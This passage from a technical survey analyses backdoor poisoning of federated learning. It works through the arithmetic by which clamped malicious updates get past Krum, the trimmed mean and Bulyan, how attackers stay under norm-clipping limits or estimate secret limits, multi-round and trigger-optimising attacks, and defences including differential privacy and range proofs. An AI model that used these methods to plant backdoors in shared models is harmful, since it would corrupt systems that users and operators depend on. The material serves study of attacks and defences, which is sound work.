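$$\text{malicious: } 11 \times 0 + 26 \times 1.04V \approx 27V$$

$$\text{honest: } 12 \times 1.04V + 25 \times 2V \approx 62V$$

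Krum selects the model with the lowest score, which is the malicious one by a wide margin. This choice is correct by Krum's criterion, because the clipped model is at most $0.2\sqrt{V}$ from the mean, while a typical honest model is $\sqrt{V}$ away, at least five times as far.

The calculation assumes that honest workers deviate from the mean independently. It also assumes that actual distances are close to their expected values, which holds when the variance is spread over many roughly independent parameters. If a few directions accounted for most of the variance, an honest worker could land near the mean by chance and score about as well as the attackers. One honest worker sat exactly on the mean in the earlier single-coordinate example, but this practically never happens with a million roughly independent parameters.

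The copies help the attacker, but Krum would choose the clipped model without them. If only one corrupted worker submits it and the other 11 submit honest models, the clipped model's score is $37 \times 1.04V$, or about $38V$, while an honest worker's score is about $73V$. This agrees with Baruch and colleagues' remark that a single malicious submission is enough against Krum. The attacker then needs the other corrupted workers only to estimate the range.

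By the same arithmetic, Krum should start rejecting the clipped model at about $z = 1.36$ with 12 copies, if the attacker uses the full allowance in every parameter. Baruch and colleagues report that Krum still selected it at $z = 1.5$ on handwritten digits. The assumptions behind the arithmetic are evidently too simple at that range, though at $z = 0.2$ the gap between 27 and 62 allows for a large error.

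Krum's worst-case guarantee does not rule any of this out. For 51 workers and 12 attackers, Bareilles and colleagues' lower bound means that some arrangement of updates moves Krum's output at least 1.3 honest spreads from the honest mean. The backdoor moves it at most 0.2 honest spreads.

A displacement of $0.2\sqrt{V}$ matters because it can point the same way every round, while the noise in honest updates changes direction. Over $T$ rounds, a constant displacement adds up to $0.2T\sqrt{V}$ and independent noise to only about $\sqrt{TV}$, so the two are equal after 25 rounds. In 2022, *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* classed the attack as "time-coupled" because its bias is hard to detect in any one round but accumulates. It also points to defences that use past gradients to filter out such attacks.

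### How much of the backdoor each rule lets through

Plain averaging dilutes the malicious contribution. If all 12 attackers shift a parameter by $0.2\sigma$, the average of 51 workers moves by $0.2\sigma \times 12/51$, or $0.047\sigma$. Krum uses a single worker's model, so if it selects a malicious one, the parameter moves by the full $0.2\sigma$.

The trimmed mean in Baruch and colleagues' experiments averages the 27 values nearest the median. At $z = 0.2$ the median usually coincides with the malicious value, so the rule averages all 12 malicious values with the 15 honest ones closest to them. If the honest values are normally distributed, this shifts the average by about $0.19\sigma$, four times the shift under plain averaging. Bulyan gives the malicious values even more weight. After its first stage keeps the 12 identical models, its second stage averages only the three values nearest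 the median, which are nearly always all malicious.

Variants of the trimmed mean appear to respond differently to this attack, although Baruch and colleagues treat them all as similar. A trimmed mean that removes the 12 highest and 12 lowest values moves by only about $0.09\sigma$, because it keeps the middle 27 values wherever the malicious ones cluster. That is half the shift of the tested variant, but twice that of plain averaging.

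The experiment that tests all this used a visible trigger. In each round the attacker took 1,000 random training images, set the 5-by-5 block of pixels in the upper left corner to maximum brightness, and trained on them with the label 0. The test applied the same pattern to other images. There were two datasets, MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Baruch and colleagues reported these percentages:

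| Rule | MNIST, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | MNIST, backdoor success | CIFAR-10, backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no attack | 96.1 | 59.6 | – | – |
| Averaging | 96.0 | 59.1 | 36.9 | 7.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 95.3 | 55.6 | 100 | 80.7 |
| Krum | 95.2 | 52.5 | 100 | 95.1 |
| Bulyan | 95.3 | 51.9 | 99.9 | 84.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack failed against plain averaging but succeeded when a robust rule replaced it. Baruch and colleagues describe averaging there as completely resilient, and the attack's 7.3% success rate is no better than chance, since about a tenth of the images belong to class 0 anyway and their test does not mention excluding those. Consistent with the arithmetic, the attack succeeded most often against Krum, which passes on the whole shift, and least often against averaging, which passes on a quarter of it.

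Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on digits but by 4.0 to 7.7 points on photographs. Baruch and colleagues argue that a server training for a new task would not know what accuracy to expect and so would probably not become suspicious. Some of the loss may not come from the attack, since Krum uses only one worker's model per round and would lose some accuracy without any attacker, but the table has no row for Krum, Bulyan or the trimmed mean without an attack. In the abstract of their NeurIPS version, Baruch and colleagues state that backdoors did not hurt accuracy on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and report a loss only on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. For CIFAR-10, that is more favourable than the figures in the first version.

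A backdoor for a single image was easier to plant. Baruch and colleagues relabeled one of the first three training images as the next class in order, and the network gave that image the attacker's label more than 95% of the time. Accuracy on clean photographs was 58.4% under averaging, 57.9% under the trimmed mean and about 54% under Krum and Bulyan.

#### The reversal at a higher z

Averaging lost its advantage against a more aggressive attack. In another MNIST experiment, Baruch and colleagues raised $z$ to 1 and $\alpha$ to 0.5. With averaging, the backdoor then succeeded 100% of the time and clean accuracy was 95.6%, while the robust rules had lower clean accuracy.

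Dilution also explains this result. At $z = 1$, averaging passes on up to $(12/51)\sigma \approx 0.24\sigma$, slightly more than the $0.2\sigma$ that Krum passed on in the earlier experiment. Krum now passes on up to a full standard deviation, which is enough to disturb the main task. Because $\alpha$ rose at the same time, the experiment cannot separate the effect of a wider interval from that of heavier training on the backdoor.

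The attacker's best $z$ therefore depends on the aggregation rule, and a test at one value can rank the rules misleadingly. Averaging looks like the safest choice at $z = 0.2$, but at $z = 1$ it lets the backdoor in without the loss of accuracy that might alert the operator. An attacker who knows that the server averages could also use model replacement, which needs no clipping. Baruch and colleagues suggest hedging by having one corrupted worker attack plain averaging while the rest carry out the clipped attack.

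### How far the 2019 result carries

One NeurIPS reviewer, playing devil's advocate, asked whether the main message of Baruch and colleagues' paper was a tautology, since defences can be expected to fail outside the conditions they assume. According to the summary of the review discussion, some of the attacked methods may still be robust in their original setting.

With 51 workers and 12 attackers, the constant $\eta$ in Blanchard and colleagues' theorem on Krum is about 23.5, so the proof requires the noise in an honest update to be less than 1/23.5, or about 4%, of the length of the true gradient. If that held, a displacement of 0.2 times the noise would be under 1% of the gradient, and the attack would have little effect in a single round. But the gradient shrinks as training converges while much of the noise remains, so the condition fails for any model trained long enough on noisy updates.

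To show that real noise is large enough, Baruch and colleagues had every worker shift all its parameters by a fixed multiple of $\sigma$ while the server used plain averaging. A shift of $0.5\sigma$ cut accuracy from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.1% to 89.0% on MNIST. A shift of $1.5\sigma$ cut it to 17.5% and 77.8%, respectively. Honest workers' parameters on these tasks therefore differ by amounts that would severely damage the model if the differences were all in the same direction. The reviewer's objection is logically valid, but the conditions the proofs need were not met even on MNIST's handwritten digits.

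#### Identically distributed data

The workers' data were identically distributed. Baruch and colleagues regard this as the harder case for an attacker, since honest models then resemble each other most. In this case the server can also do the most to reduce the noise that the attack exploits. According to *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023), variance-reduction schemes can counter malicious workers here but help little when the data differ between workers.

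Non-IID data thus widen the interval and make it harder to shrink, but they also make the attacker's estimate of it less reliable. A few corrupted clients with unusual data may find a mean and spread quite unlike those of the honest majority, and the clamp then gives no protection. Lyu and colleagues criticise fixed bounds for this reason. The original experiments include no non-IID case, so they do not show which effect is larger.

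#### The share of corrupted workers

In the backdoor experiments, the attacker controlled 24% of the workers, a very large share for a deployment with millions of clients. A smaller share leaves the attacker a much narrower interval against the median and rules built around it. At 1%, the attacker can move the median by only about $0.013\sigma$.

Krum offers no such protection, since it can select a single well-placed malicious model as its output. In Baruch and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, where the attacker aimed to stop learning and shifted every parameter by $1\sigma$, 5% of the workers were enough to cut accuracy by 33% under Krum. They did not repeat the backdoor experiment with smaller shares, so the table above does not show how well a backdoor works at 5%.

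#### Small models and untested defences

The digit network had about 80,000 parameters and the photograph network about a million. A reviewer called Baruch and colleagues' experiments oversimplified, with three models on small datasets and one fixed arrangement of workers, and asked exactly when the attack should be expected to break a given defence. The Krum calculation partly answers this question. It requires the variance to be spread over many parameters but does not otherwise depend on their number, so larger models do not obviously weaken the attack. Only experiments can show whether a backdoor fits inside the interval.

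The same reviewer pointed to a missing competitor, DRACO, a 2018 method in which workers compute redundant gradients. DRACO makes no assumption about how malicious workers behave, so the clipped attack does not contradict its guarantee. But redundancy requires several workers to process the same examples, which a server cannot arrange when each client's data are private.

#### Identical submissions

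Twelve exact copies of one model are easy to spot because the squared distance between any two of them is zero, while the squared distance between two honest models is about $2V$. FoolsGold would give the copies almost no influence, but Baruch and colleagues did not test it.

Removing duplicates does not protect Krum, because the attack needs only one copy. However, even a lone clipped model is unusually close to the honest workers, at about $1.04V$ from each, while they are about $2V$ from each other. Krum selects for this closeness. A server that treated it as suspicious could catch the attack as published. An attacker could restore the usual distances by adding random noise to the model, but Krum would then no longer prefer it.

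### Later tests

Later papers call the attack LIE or ALIE and use it as a standard test for new aggregation rules. In 2022, *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* still counted it among the strongest attacks for identically distributed data. Its success at disrupting training is weaker evidence that it can plant backdoors, since the two aims need different values of $z$ and are measured differently.

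In 2023, Lyu and colleagues made the comparison closest to the federated backdoor setting. They tested the attack as one of three older baselines against 13 defences, on clothing images (Fashion-MNIST), CIFAR-100 and a table of loan records. None of the three baselines overcame every defence, and they conclude that existing defences can effectively mitigate such attacks. This contradicts the 2019 paper's claim that the attack evades all existing defences, partly because more defences existed by 2023. Lyu and colleagues were also presenting a rival attack, so they had a reason to show the older ones at a disadvantage.

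Published success rates in this field need independent checking. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, reviewed the official code of federated backdoor attacks and found errors in several that inflated the reported performance. They also found severe inconsistencies in test setup between studies. The figures of 80.7%, 95.1% and 84.3% come from one team's experiments with one arrangement of 51 workers. The mechanism behind them is better supported, because the Krum and median calculations follow from the rules themselves when honest noise is large and roughly independent across workers.

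## Setting a limit on the size of updates

The clamped model in *A Little Is Enough* gets past rules that compare clients because it resembles an honest submission. Server-side clipping instead limits the length of each update without comparing clients. It leaves any update of length up to $M$ unchanged, whatever its direction, so the defence works only if no update within that limit can plant a useful backdoor.

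### Training a backdoor inside the limit

With $n$ equally weighted clients and a server learning rate of $\eta$, clipping lets one client move the global model by at most $\eta M/n$ in a round, and $f$ attackers pushing in the same direction can move it by at most $\eta f M/n$. In the earlier example of 30 clients, with $M = 3$ and $\eta = 1$, the maximum is 0.1 for one attacker and 0.5 for five. The formula in Sun and colleagues' paper adds the clipped updates without dividing by the number of clients, but their figures for how far an attacker can move the model show that they averaged.

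A size limit is less effective if the server weights updates by the number of examples each client reports. An attacker among 30 clients who claims ten times as much data as each other client gets a weight of 10/39 and can move the model by 0.77. In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) call such weighting unsafe without further precautions and use unweighted averages.

An attacker who knows $M$ could train a backdoored model freely and then shrink its update to length $M$. Averaging shrinks it by another factor of 30, and a backdoor that works after a large change to the model may not work after a small step in the same direction. Sun and colleagues' norm-bounded attack looks instead for a backdoor among models that are already close to the global one. It uses projected gradient descent, which alternates ordinary training with a correction:

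$$w \leftarrow w_t + (w - w_t)\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{M/\beta}{\|w - w_t\|_2}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is the boost factor from model replacement, 30 in this example. If training has moved the model further than $M/\beta$ from $w_t$, the correction moves it straight back towards $w_t$ until it is at that distance. Otherwise it changes nothing. After several repetitions, the attacker submits $\beta(w - w_t)$. This update has length at most $M$, so the server leaves it unchanged, and averaging only cancels the boost.

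For $M = 3$, the attacker's model must stay within 0.1 of the global model, which is also the largest distance the limit allows. The attack can therefore use the full distance, though not necessarily in the most effective direction. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might do better by constructing the worst permitted update directly or by planning across several rounds.

### The 2019 test on handwritten digits

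Sun and colleagues used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits sorted by writer, with 3,383 users who each had about 100 images. In every round, 30 of them trained a small convolutional network for five passes over their own data. The attacker wanted the model to classify about 300 images of 7s, written by 30 particular people, as 1s. One attacker took part in every round, which corresponds to 3.3% of all clients being malicious.

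Limits of 3, 5 and 10 keep the attacker's model within 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33 of the global one. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 3, or 1.5 times that length, stopped the attack with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5, or 2.5 times that length, could have looked like a comfortable margin to an operator, but it let the backdoor in.

The limit that works also depends on the backdoor. At a limit of 10, Sun and colleagues varied the number of targeted writers from 10 to 50 and found that the attack became harder as the number grew. They attribute this partly to the network having more to fit without losing accuracy on its main task, and partly to honest clients training on correctly labelled copies of the same digits, which undoes the damage. A limit that blocks a backdoor covering 30 writers may therefore be too loose to block one that covers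 fewer.

At a limit of 5, adding a small amount of Gaussian noise to every parameter weakened the attack further with little loss of accuracy. The attacker's contribution is small after clipping, so modest noise can disturb it. Sun and colleagues call this combination weak differential privacy, because the method comes from privacy research but the noise is too small to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

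The noise level is ambiguous. The text gives 0.025 as the variance of the noise, but the figure caption gives it as $\sigma$, the usual symbol for the standard deviation. If 0.025 is the variance, the standard deviation is 0.158, more than six times as large. A standard deviation of 0.025 is more plausible, because noise with a standard deviation of 0.158 in each parameter would build up to a standard deviation of about 1.6 over 100 rounds if training did nothing to counter it, and a small network would be unlikely to keep its accuracy.

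### Earlier clipping tests on word prediction

A year before, Bagdasaryan and colleagues had reached a less favourable verdict on clipping and noise. Their attacker can build evasion into training with a method called constrain-and-scale, which minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$$

The first term measures errors on a mix of ordinary and backdoor examples. The second measures how anomalous the model looks to the server's detector, and the attacker can use whatever measure the detector uses, such as distance from the global model or the angle to it. The penalty in *A Little Is Enough* is similar, but it measures distance relative to each parameter's allowed range.

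Bagdasaryan and colleagues found, however, that training without a constraint and then scaling the update to the limit works better against a detector that checks only the update's length. Their explanation is that unconstrained training enlarges the parameters that matter most to the backdoor. The constraint they compared against was a penalty, which is less strict than a projection, so their result does not settle whether projected gradient descent works better than simple rescaling.

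"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" tests clipping and added noise on a word predictor with 10 million parameters and 1,000 participants in the round. The attacker knew the clipping limit, since the server has to send it to every client that clips its own update. The backdoor remained effective if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a single round. Limits low enough and noise high enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced the accuracy of ordinary word prediction.

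Sun and colleagues found the opposite, that clipping does almost no harm to the model's performance, but they tested an easier case for the defender. Their honest clients could correct the backdoor, and their task, digit recognition, is simpler than predicting the next word from a vocabulary of 50,000. Even in the word-prediction test, clipping had some effect. For five of the ten trigger sentences, the backdoored model required an update longer than 15, the limit used in the noise experiments.

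### Backdoors on rare inputs

Whether a backdoor fits depends a great deal on what it has to change. Bagdasaryan and colleagues taught a word predictor to finish "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" and measured the length of the boosted update, then varied single words:

| Last word of the trigger | Word to predict | Length of update |
|---|---|---|
| is | palatable | 89.5 |
| is | delicious | 53.3 |
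| looks | delicious | 45.7 |
| is | amazing | 37.3 |
| tastes | delicious | 26.7 |

A backdoor needs a smaller update when its trigger is rare and its target word is common. Replacing "is" in the trigger with "tastes", which occurs about 800 times less often in the data, halves the length of the update. The model was trained on few examples of what follows the rarer phrase, so its parameters have to change less.

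*Attack of the Tails* (2020) turned this into a general method by choosing backdoor inputs from the edges of the data distribution. In Wen and colleagues' summary, backdoors work much better on inputs that are rare in training, such as aeroplanes of one particular colour, because other users' updates barely affect the model's predictions on them. However, rare inputs don't come up often, so the backdoor affects fewer predictions.

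This removes the correction that helped the defence in the 2019 test. A length limit forces the attacker to take small steps, and between attacks, honest clients with correct examples undo them. If no honest client has such examples, the small steps add up. A defender who tests clipping only with a common class, such as 7s, will overestimate how well it works.

### Adding noise and differential privacy

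Differential privacy gives the combination of clipping and noise a formal guarantee. A training procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $R$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in R] + \delta$$

In the version relevant here, one "record" is everything a client contributes. Let $R$ be the set of models that contain a certain backdoor. If such a model would arise with a probability of 1% without the attacker, then at $\varepsilon = 3$ one attacker can raise this to at most about 20%, since $e^3 \approx 20$. At $\varepsilon = 8$ the factor is almost 3,000, so the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The guarantee also weakens quickly with several attackers, because the exponent grows with their number. For two attackers at $\varepsilon = 3$, the factor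 is about 400. Only experiments can show whether there is any protection beyond this guarantee.

Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, ran such experiments. In central differential privacy, the server clips the updates, averages them and adds noise, keeping account of the privacy lost over all rounds. In local differential privacy, each client clips and adds noise during its own training. They compared both with plain clipping and with weak differential privacy on digits, using 2,400 clients, 24 per round, one of them malicious. The trigger was a single white pixel in the corner. After 300 rounds they found:

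| Defence on EMNIST | Backdoor accuracy (%) | Main accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 92 |
| Limit of 5 | 37 | about 90 |
| Limit of 5 with noise | 16 | about 90 |
| Limit of 3 | 7 | about 90 |
| Central, $\varepsilon = 8$ | 38 | 83 |
| Central, $\varepsilon = 3$ | 6 | 78 |
| Local, $\varepsilon = 7.5$ | 47 | 82 |
| Local, $\varepsilon = 3$ | 10 | 62 or 69 |

The text gives two figures for the last entry. Naseri and colleagues conclude that differential privacy defends better than the 2019 methods, and their introduction supports this by comparing differential privacy with a limit of 5. Their result on digits with a limit of 3 contradicts this conclusion. That limit reduced backdoor accuracy to 7%, one point above the best differential privacy setting, and kept main accuracy about 12 points higher. Differential privacy may still be worth the loss of accuracy to an operator who also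 wants privacy, which clipping alone does not provide.

Clipping did less on other tasks. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 10 cut the success rate of a backdoor that made the model classify red cars as cats from about 90% to 26%, and adding noise reduced it to 14%. The success rates of three word-prediction backdoors on Reddit comments fell only from around 80% to between 60% and 70%. With noise, they still succeeded 55% to 60% of the time, while accuracy on the main task dropped from 20% to 17%. These results agree better with Bagdasaryan and colleagues' pessimism than with the 2019 digit test, although Naseri and colleagues tried only one limit on each task.

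The defence also weakens as the number of attackers grows, as expected from the bound $\eta f M/n$. In a separate digit experiment where all 100 clients took part in every round and half were malicious, the backdoor's success rate was about 47% with a limit of 5, and adding noise lowered it only to 42%.

Another weakness of local differential privacy is that it relies on clients to do the clipping and add the noise, and malicious clients can skip both. When Naseri and colleagues let attackers do this, the backdoor became stronger than with no defence, because only the honest clients' updates were noisy.

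### Planning for later rounds

In all of the attacks so far, the attacker trains a backdoor for the current global model and hopes that it survives. Sun and colleagues had left open the possibility of planning ahead, and Wen and colleagues built an attack in which the attacker does this against servers that limit the length of updates. The attacker controls one client in a round and may have to wait many rounds for another chance.

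The attacker first simulates the future. Using only local data, it imitates several other clients, averages their updates with the malicious one, and continues the simulated training for $k$ rounds. This gives predicted global models $w_1, \dots, w_k$, all of which depend on the malicious submission $v$. The attacker then adjusts $v$ to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big[\ell_{\text{backdoor}}\big(w_i(v)\big) + \ell_{\text{clean}}\big(w_i(v)\big)\Big]$$

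by computing gradients back through the simulated rounds. The first term covers the attacker's inputs and labels, the second ordinary examples. A change that other clients would soon overwrite does little for the later terms of the sum, so the optimisation favours changes that last.

In the main test on photographs, 10 of 100 clients took part in each round and the attacker got 100 turns at random among the first 500 rounds. The table gives average backdoor accuracy after the last attack, over five runs, against a baseline that trains for the current round only and scales its update to the limit:

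| Task | Baseline (%) | With simulated rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 47.6 | 73.8 |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 59.4 | 80.6 |
| Reddit word prediction | 11.0 | 31.3 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 26.9 | 29.9 |

The gain was smallest for tweets, where the backdoor was already triggered by a rare input, the name of the film director Yorgos Lanthimos. Anticipating what honest clients will do helps little if they seldom overwrite the backdoor. The attack also needed more rounds when more than 20 clients took part in each round, and it weakened as the clients' data became more different. Non-IID data usually help an attacker, but here they presumably made it harder to predict the other clients' behaviour from one client's data.

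Wen and colleagues then replaced the length limit with other rules. Krum, Multi-Krum and the coordinate-wise median stopped the attack but noticeably reduced ordinary accuracy. The trimmed mean reduced accuracy less but let the backdoor in, though it faded sooner. A lone attacker's update that uses the full permitted length may stand out from shorter honest updates, which would explain why Krum rejects it. Wen and colleagues say that they did not design the attack to break these rules, so we cannot tell from this result how an attacker who trained against both a length limit and Krum would fare.

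They recommend keeping the limit and adding other defences. They describe the limit as widely adopted in industrial systems, unlike the robust aggregation rules. A plausible reason is that the robust rules reduce accuracy. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction task, aggregating with a median reduced accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attacker.

### Tuning the trigger instead of the model

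The limit looks even weaker against the attacks in two papers from 2025. In both, the attacker redesigns the trigger during training so that the model needs to change less to respond to it.

*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven attacks on CIFAR-10. A quarter of the 200 clients were malicious, and 10 clients took part in each round. The server clipped updates to a maximum length of 3. The paper's own attack, EDBA, searches for a trigger that makes the model's output on the altered image as different as possible from its output on the clean one. It then trains the backdoor with a penalty on distance from the global model, which keeps the update short.

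| Attack | No defence (%) | Limit of 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling (model replacement) | 100.0 | 10.3 |
| Neurotoxin | 95.2 | 10.1 |
| Chameleon | 97.5 | 95.3 |
| IBA | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| A3FL | 100.0 | 99.95 |
| EDBA | 100.0 | 99.75 |

The seventh attack, which only poisoned training data, hardly worked even without a defence. Clipping defeated the scaled update, which it was meant to stop, and Neurotoxin, which hides a fixed trigger in parameters that honest clients rarely change. Three of the four attacks that survived clipping, IBA, A3FL and EDBA, adapt the trigger. However, with a quarter of clients malicious, an average round has 2.5 attackers, who can together move the model by 0.75, several times as far as one attacker could in the 2019 test.

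*DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assumes a much weaker attacker. Only one of 100 clients is malicious, and the server selects 10 clients in each of the attack's 50 rounds, so the attacker can expect to be selected about five times. The attacker also does not know which defence the server uses.

Before each submission, the attacker copies the global model $K$ times and trains every copy briefly on a different part of its data, with a different learning rate. The copies $f_1, \dots, f_K$ stand in for the models that other clients might produce. The attacker then looks for one trigger $g$ that works on all of them:

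$$\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ell\big(f_i(x \oplus g),\, y^*\big)$$

The search gives more weight to copies on which the trigger already works well, and it takes larger steps when similar changes would improve the trigger across copies. The attacker then trains on images carrying the finished trigger and submits the update without scaling it.

On CIFAR-10 with mildly non-IID data, this attack succeeded 100% of the time at a limit of 1.0 and 90.64% of the time at 0.1. A3FL with one client succeeded 99.24% of the time at 1.0 and 23.69% at 0.1, and with five clients it reached 79.36% at 0.1. Neurotoxin failed with one client whether or not the server clipped updates. With ten clients, it succeeded 63.5% of the time against plain averaging and 3.35% at a limit of 1.0.

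The figure of 90.64% is surprising because the attacker could change the model so little. At a limit of 0.1 with 10 equally weighted clients, one submission moves the model by at most 0.01. Five submissions move it by at most 0.05, half of what a single round allowed at the limit that worked in 2019. Lengths in different networks are not directly comparable, but the small change suggests that the trigger itself accounts for most of the result.

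If so, the attack is close to an adversarial example, an input altered so that an unmodified model misclassifies it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who can alter inputs while the model is in use does not need to poison training. A test of clipping against such attacks should apply the optimised trigger to a model trained without the attacker. If the trigger also works on that model, no limit on the size of updates can prevent the attack.

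Qin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found that A3FL passes a limit that stops older attacks. Each team was testing an attack of its own, and *BackFed* has shown how coding errors can inflate such figures. But neither team designed A3FL, so their results for it are fair evidence against relying on clipping alone.

### Choosing the limit

Sun and colleagues leave the choice of $M$ as an open problem. An operator cannot tune $M$ by measuring backdoor success, because the backdoor is unknown. The operator can observe ordinary accuracy and, without secure aggregation, the lengths of the updates.

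A fixed limit is the simplest choice, but a useful value depends on the network, the learning rate and the number of local training steps, so a limit of 3 may suit one model but not another. It also depends on the stage of training. If honest updates become shorter as the model converges, a limit that suited the first rounds lets the attacker's updates exceed honest ones by a growing margin. The attacker also benefits most in late rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted early disappeared quickly, while those planted near convergence tended to last.

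A limit that is too high gives the attacker more influence than any honest client. When honest updates have length 2 and the limit is 10, one attacker can have as much influence as five honest clients whose updates all point in the same direction. A limit that is too low shortens honest updates and slows training. It affects clients with unusual data most if their updates are the longest, and learning from such clients is a main reason for using federated learning.

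Lowering the limit also stops reducing the attacker's share of the total once the limit reaches the length of honest updates. Suppose every honest update has length 2. At $M = 3$ the attacker can send an update 1.5 times as long as an honest one, and at $M = 2$ one of equal length. At $M = 1$ the server halves the honest updates too, so the attacker's share is the same as at $M = 2$. Training takes smaller steps, and if the operator raises the server learning rate to compensate, the attacker's steps grow too. A sensible fixed limit is therefore the lowest one that leaves ordinary accuracy intact. The digit experiments support this, since a limit of 3 reduced accuracy no more than a limit of 5 and blocked far more of the attack.

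The server can instead set $M$ in each round to a quantile of the lengths it observes, so that the limit falls as the honest updates shrink. The median is a natural choice because attackers can shift it only by a limited amount. If six of 30 clients are attackers and send very long updates, the limit rises from the median of the honest lengths to about their 63rd percentile. But a median limit clips half of the clients' updates every round, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues rejected it for their word predictor because it greatly reduced accuracy.

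Setting the limit at a higher quantile leaves more honest updates under it but makes it easier to manipulate. At the 90th percentile with 30 clients, the limit is the 27th shortest length. Three attackers can raise it no further than the length of the longest honest update, but a fourth lets them raise it as far as they like, because one of their own lengths is then the 27th shortest. In general, a limit at quantile $q$ fails once the attackers' share of the round exceeds $1 - q$. Because the server selects clients at random, the attackers' share of some rounds can be well above their share of the whole population.

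An adaptive limit moves gradually over many rounds. *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (2019) uses the rule

$$M_{t+1} = M_t\, \exp\big(-\lambda\,(b_t - q)\big)$$

where $b_t$ is the share of clients whose updates are no longer than $M_t$, $q$ is the target share and $\lambda$ sets the speed. If too many updates fit, the limit falls, and if too few fit, it rises. One strange round has little effect, which is an advantage over recomputing the quantile each time. A persistent group of attackers can still lie about their lengths. If four clients in 30 always report that their updates are too long, $b_t$ never exceeds 0.87, and a target of 0.9 makes the limit grow round after round. With a target of 0.5, the same four can only push it to about the 58th percentile of honest lengths.

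Keeping the limit secret adds little protection, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe two ways to estimate it. The attacker can have one client send longer and longer updates until the server bans it. Or the attacker can train several models honestly and measure their updates, assuming that the server must accept most honest clients. Attackers who controlled 5 of 100 participants and divided the scaled update among them sent updates of normal length and still reached 50% backdoor accuracy.

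### Enforcing the limit when updates are hidden

Secure aggregation prevents the server from measuring or clipping individual updates. Clients can clip their own updates, but attackers won't. Clipping the total doesn't help either, because it shortens the total without changing its direction. If one attacker sends an update of length 300 and 29 honest clients send updates of length 2, the total points almost entirely in the attacker's direction, even after clipping.

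Sun and colleagues point to range proofs as a way out. A range proof is a cryptographic proof that a hidden number lies within a stated interval, and it reveals nothing else about the number. For a length limit, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Each client rounds its update to whole numbers on a fixed scale, since the cryptography works with integers.
2. It sends a commitment to each number, a coded value that fixes the number without disclosing it.
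3. It proves that the squares of the committed numbers add up to no more than $M^2$ on that scale.
4. The server discards any client whose proof fails.
5. The server combines the remaining commitments and checks that they match the total from secure aggregation, so that no client can prove one update and submit another.

The arithmetic in the third step wraps around after a very large number, like a clock, so an attacker could choose a huge value whose square wraps around to a small one. Each parameter therefore needs its own range proof as well, which is the source of the overhead. A round with 1,000 clients and a million parameters has a billion ranges to prove. If every parameter has its own 32-byte commitment, a common size, each client sends 32 megabytes of commitments in addition to the update, which takes about 4 megabytes in ordinary 32-bit numbers.

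Techniques such as Bulletproofs make the proofs short by handling many values together, but producing and checking them still requires computation for every parameter. In 2019 Sun and colleagues called efficient implementation an active research problem. *RoFL* (2021) then built a system that combines secure aggregation with proofs that each hidden update stays within a norm bound.

A variant that takes less computation omits the sum of squares and proves only that every parameter lies within some bound $b$, which limits the length much more loosely. With a million parameters, guaranteeing a length of at most 3 requires $b = 0.003$, and honest clients would have to clip any parameter that moved further than that. With $b = 0.01$, fewer parameters would need clipping, but an attacker who moves every parameter by the full amount gets an update of length 10.

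The limit has to be public when clients must prove that they meet it, so it is realistic to assume that the attacker knows $M$. The server cannot compute a quantile from lengths it never sees, but it can still use the adaptive rule, which needs only the share of updates within the limit. Each client can report yes or no for its own update, and secure aggregation can add up the answers. The median and Krum stopped Wen and colleagues' attack where a length limit did not, but such proofs do not help with either rule because both need the updates themselves.

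## Allowing for attackers who do not rely on fixed bounds

A server may publish a limit on the length of updates, but nobody publishes the range of values that honest parameters take, so an attacker who clamps each parameter has to estimate it. Lyu and colleagues argue that such estimates fail in practice, especially with non-IID data. Clamping to too narrow a range removes the backdoor, while clamping to too wide a range makes the poisoned model worse at the main task and easier for a filter to spot.

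Naseri and colleagues repeat the criticism in *BadVFL*, but their experiments concern vertical federated learning and add no separate evidence for it.

Lyu and colleagues direct the criticism at two papers, but the length limit in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* does not depend on how much the clients' data differ. *A Little Is Enough* does depend on such an estimate and assumes identically distributed data. Lyu and colleagues also write that its attack requires the parameters that honest clients submit, although Baruch and colleagues designed it to work without them.

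Small groups of attackers, however, get poor estimates. With 4 attackers among 20 clients, the most in Lyu and colleagues' tests, the derivation for the median gives $z = 0.16$. A mean estimated from four clients has a standard error of $0.5\sigma$, about three times $0.16\sigma$. With non-IID data, part of this error persists from round to round because each client keeps the same unusual data.

### Replacing the clamp with penalties

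Lyu and colleagues' own attack, Cerberus Poisoning or CerP (2023), sets no interval for any parameter. The attackers do not know the aggregation rule and do not see honest clients' models, but they share their poisoned models with one another. In each round they look for a trigger $g$ and a poisoned model $w_i$ for each malicious client $i$ that minimise

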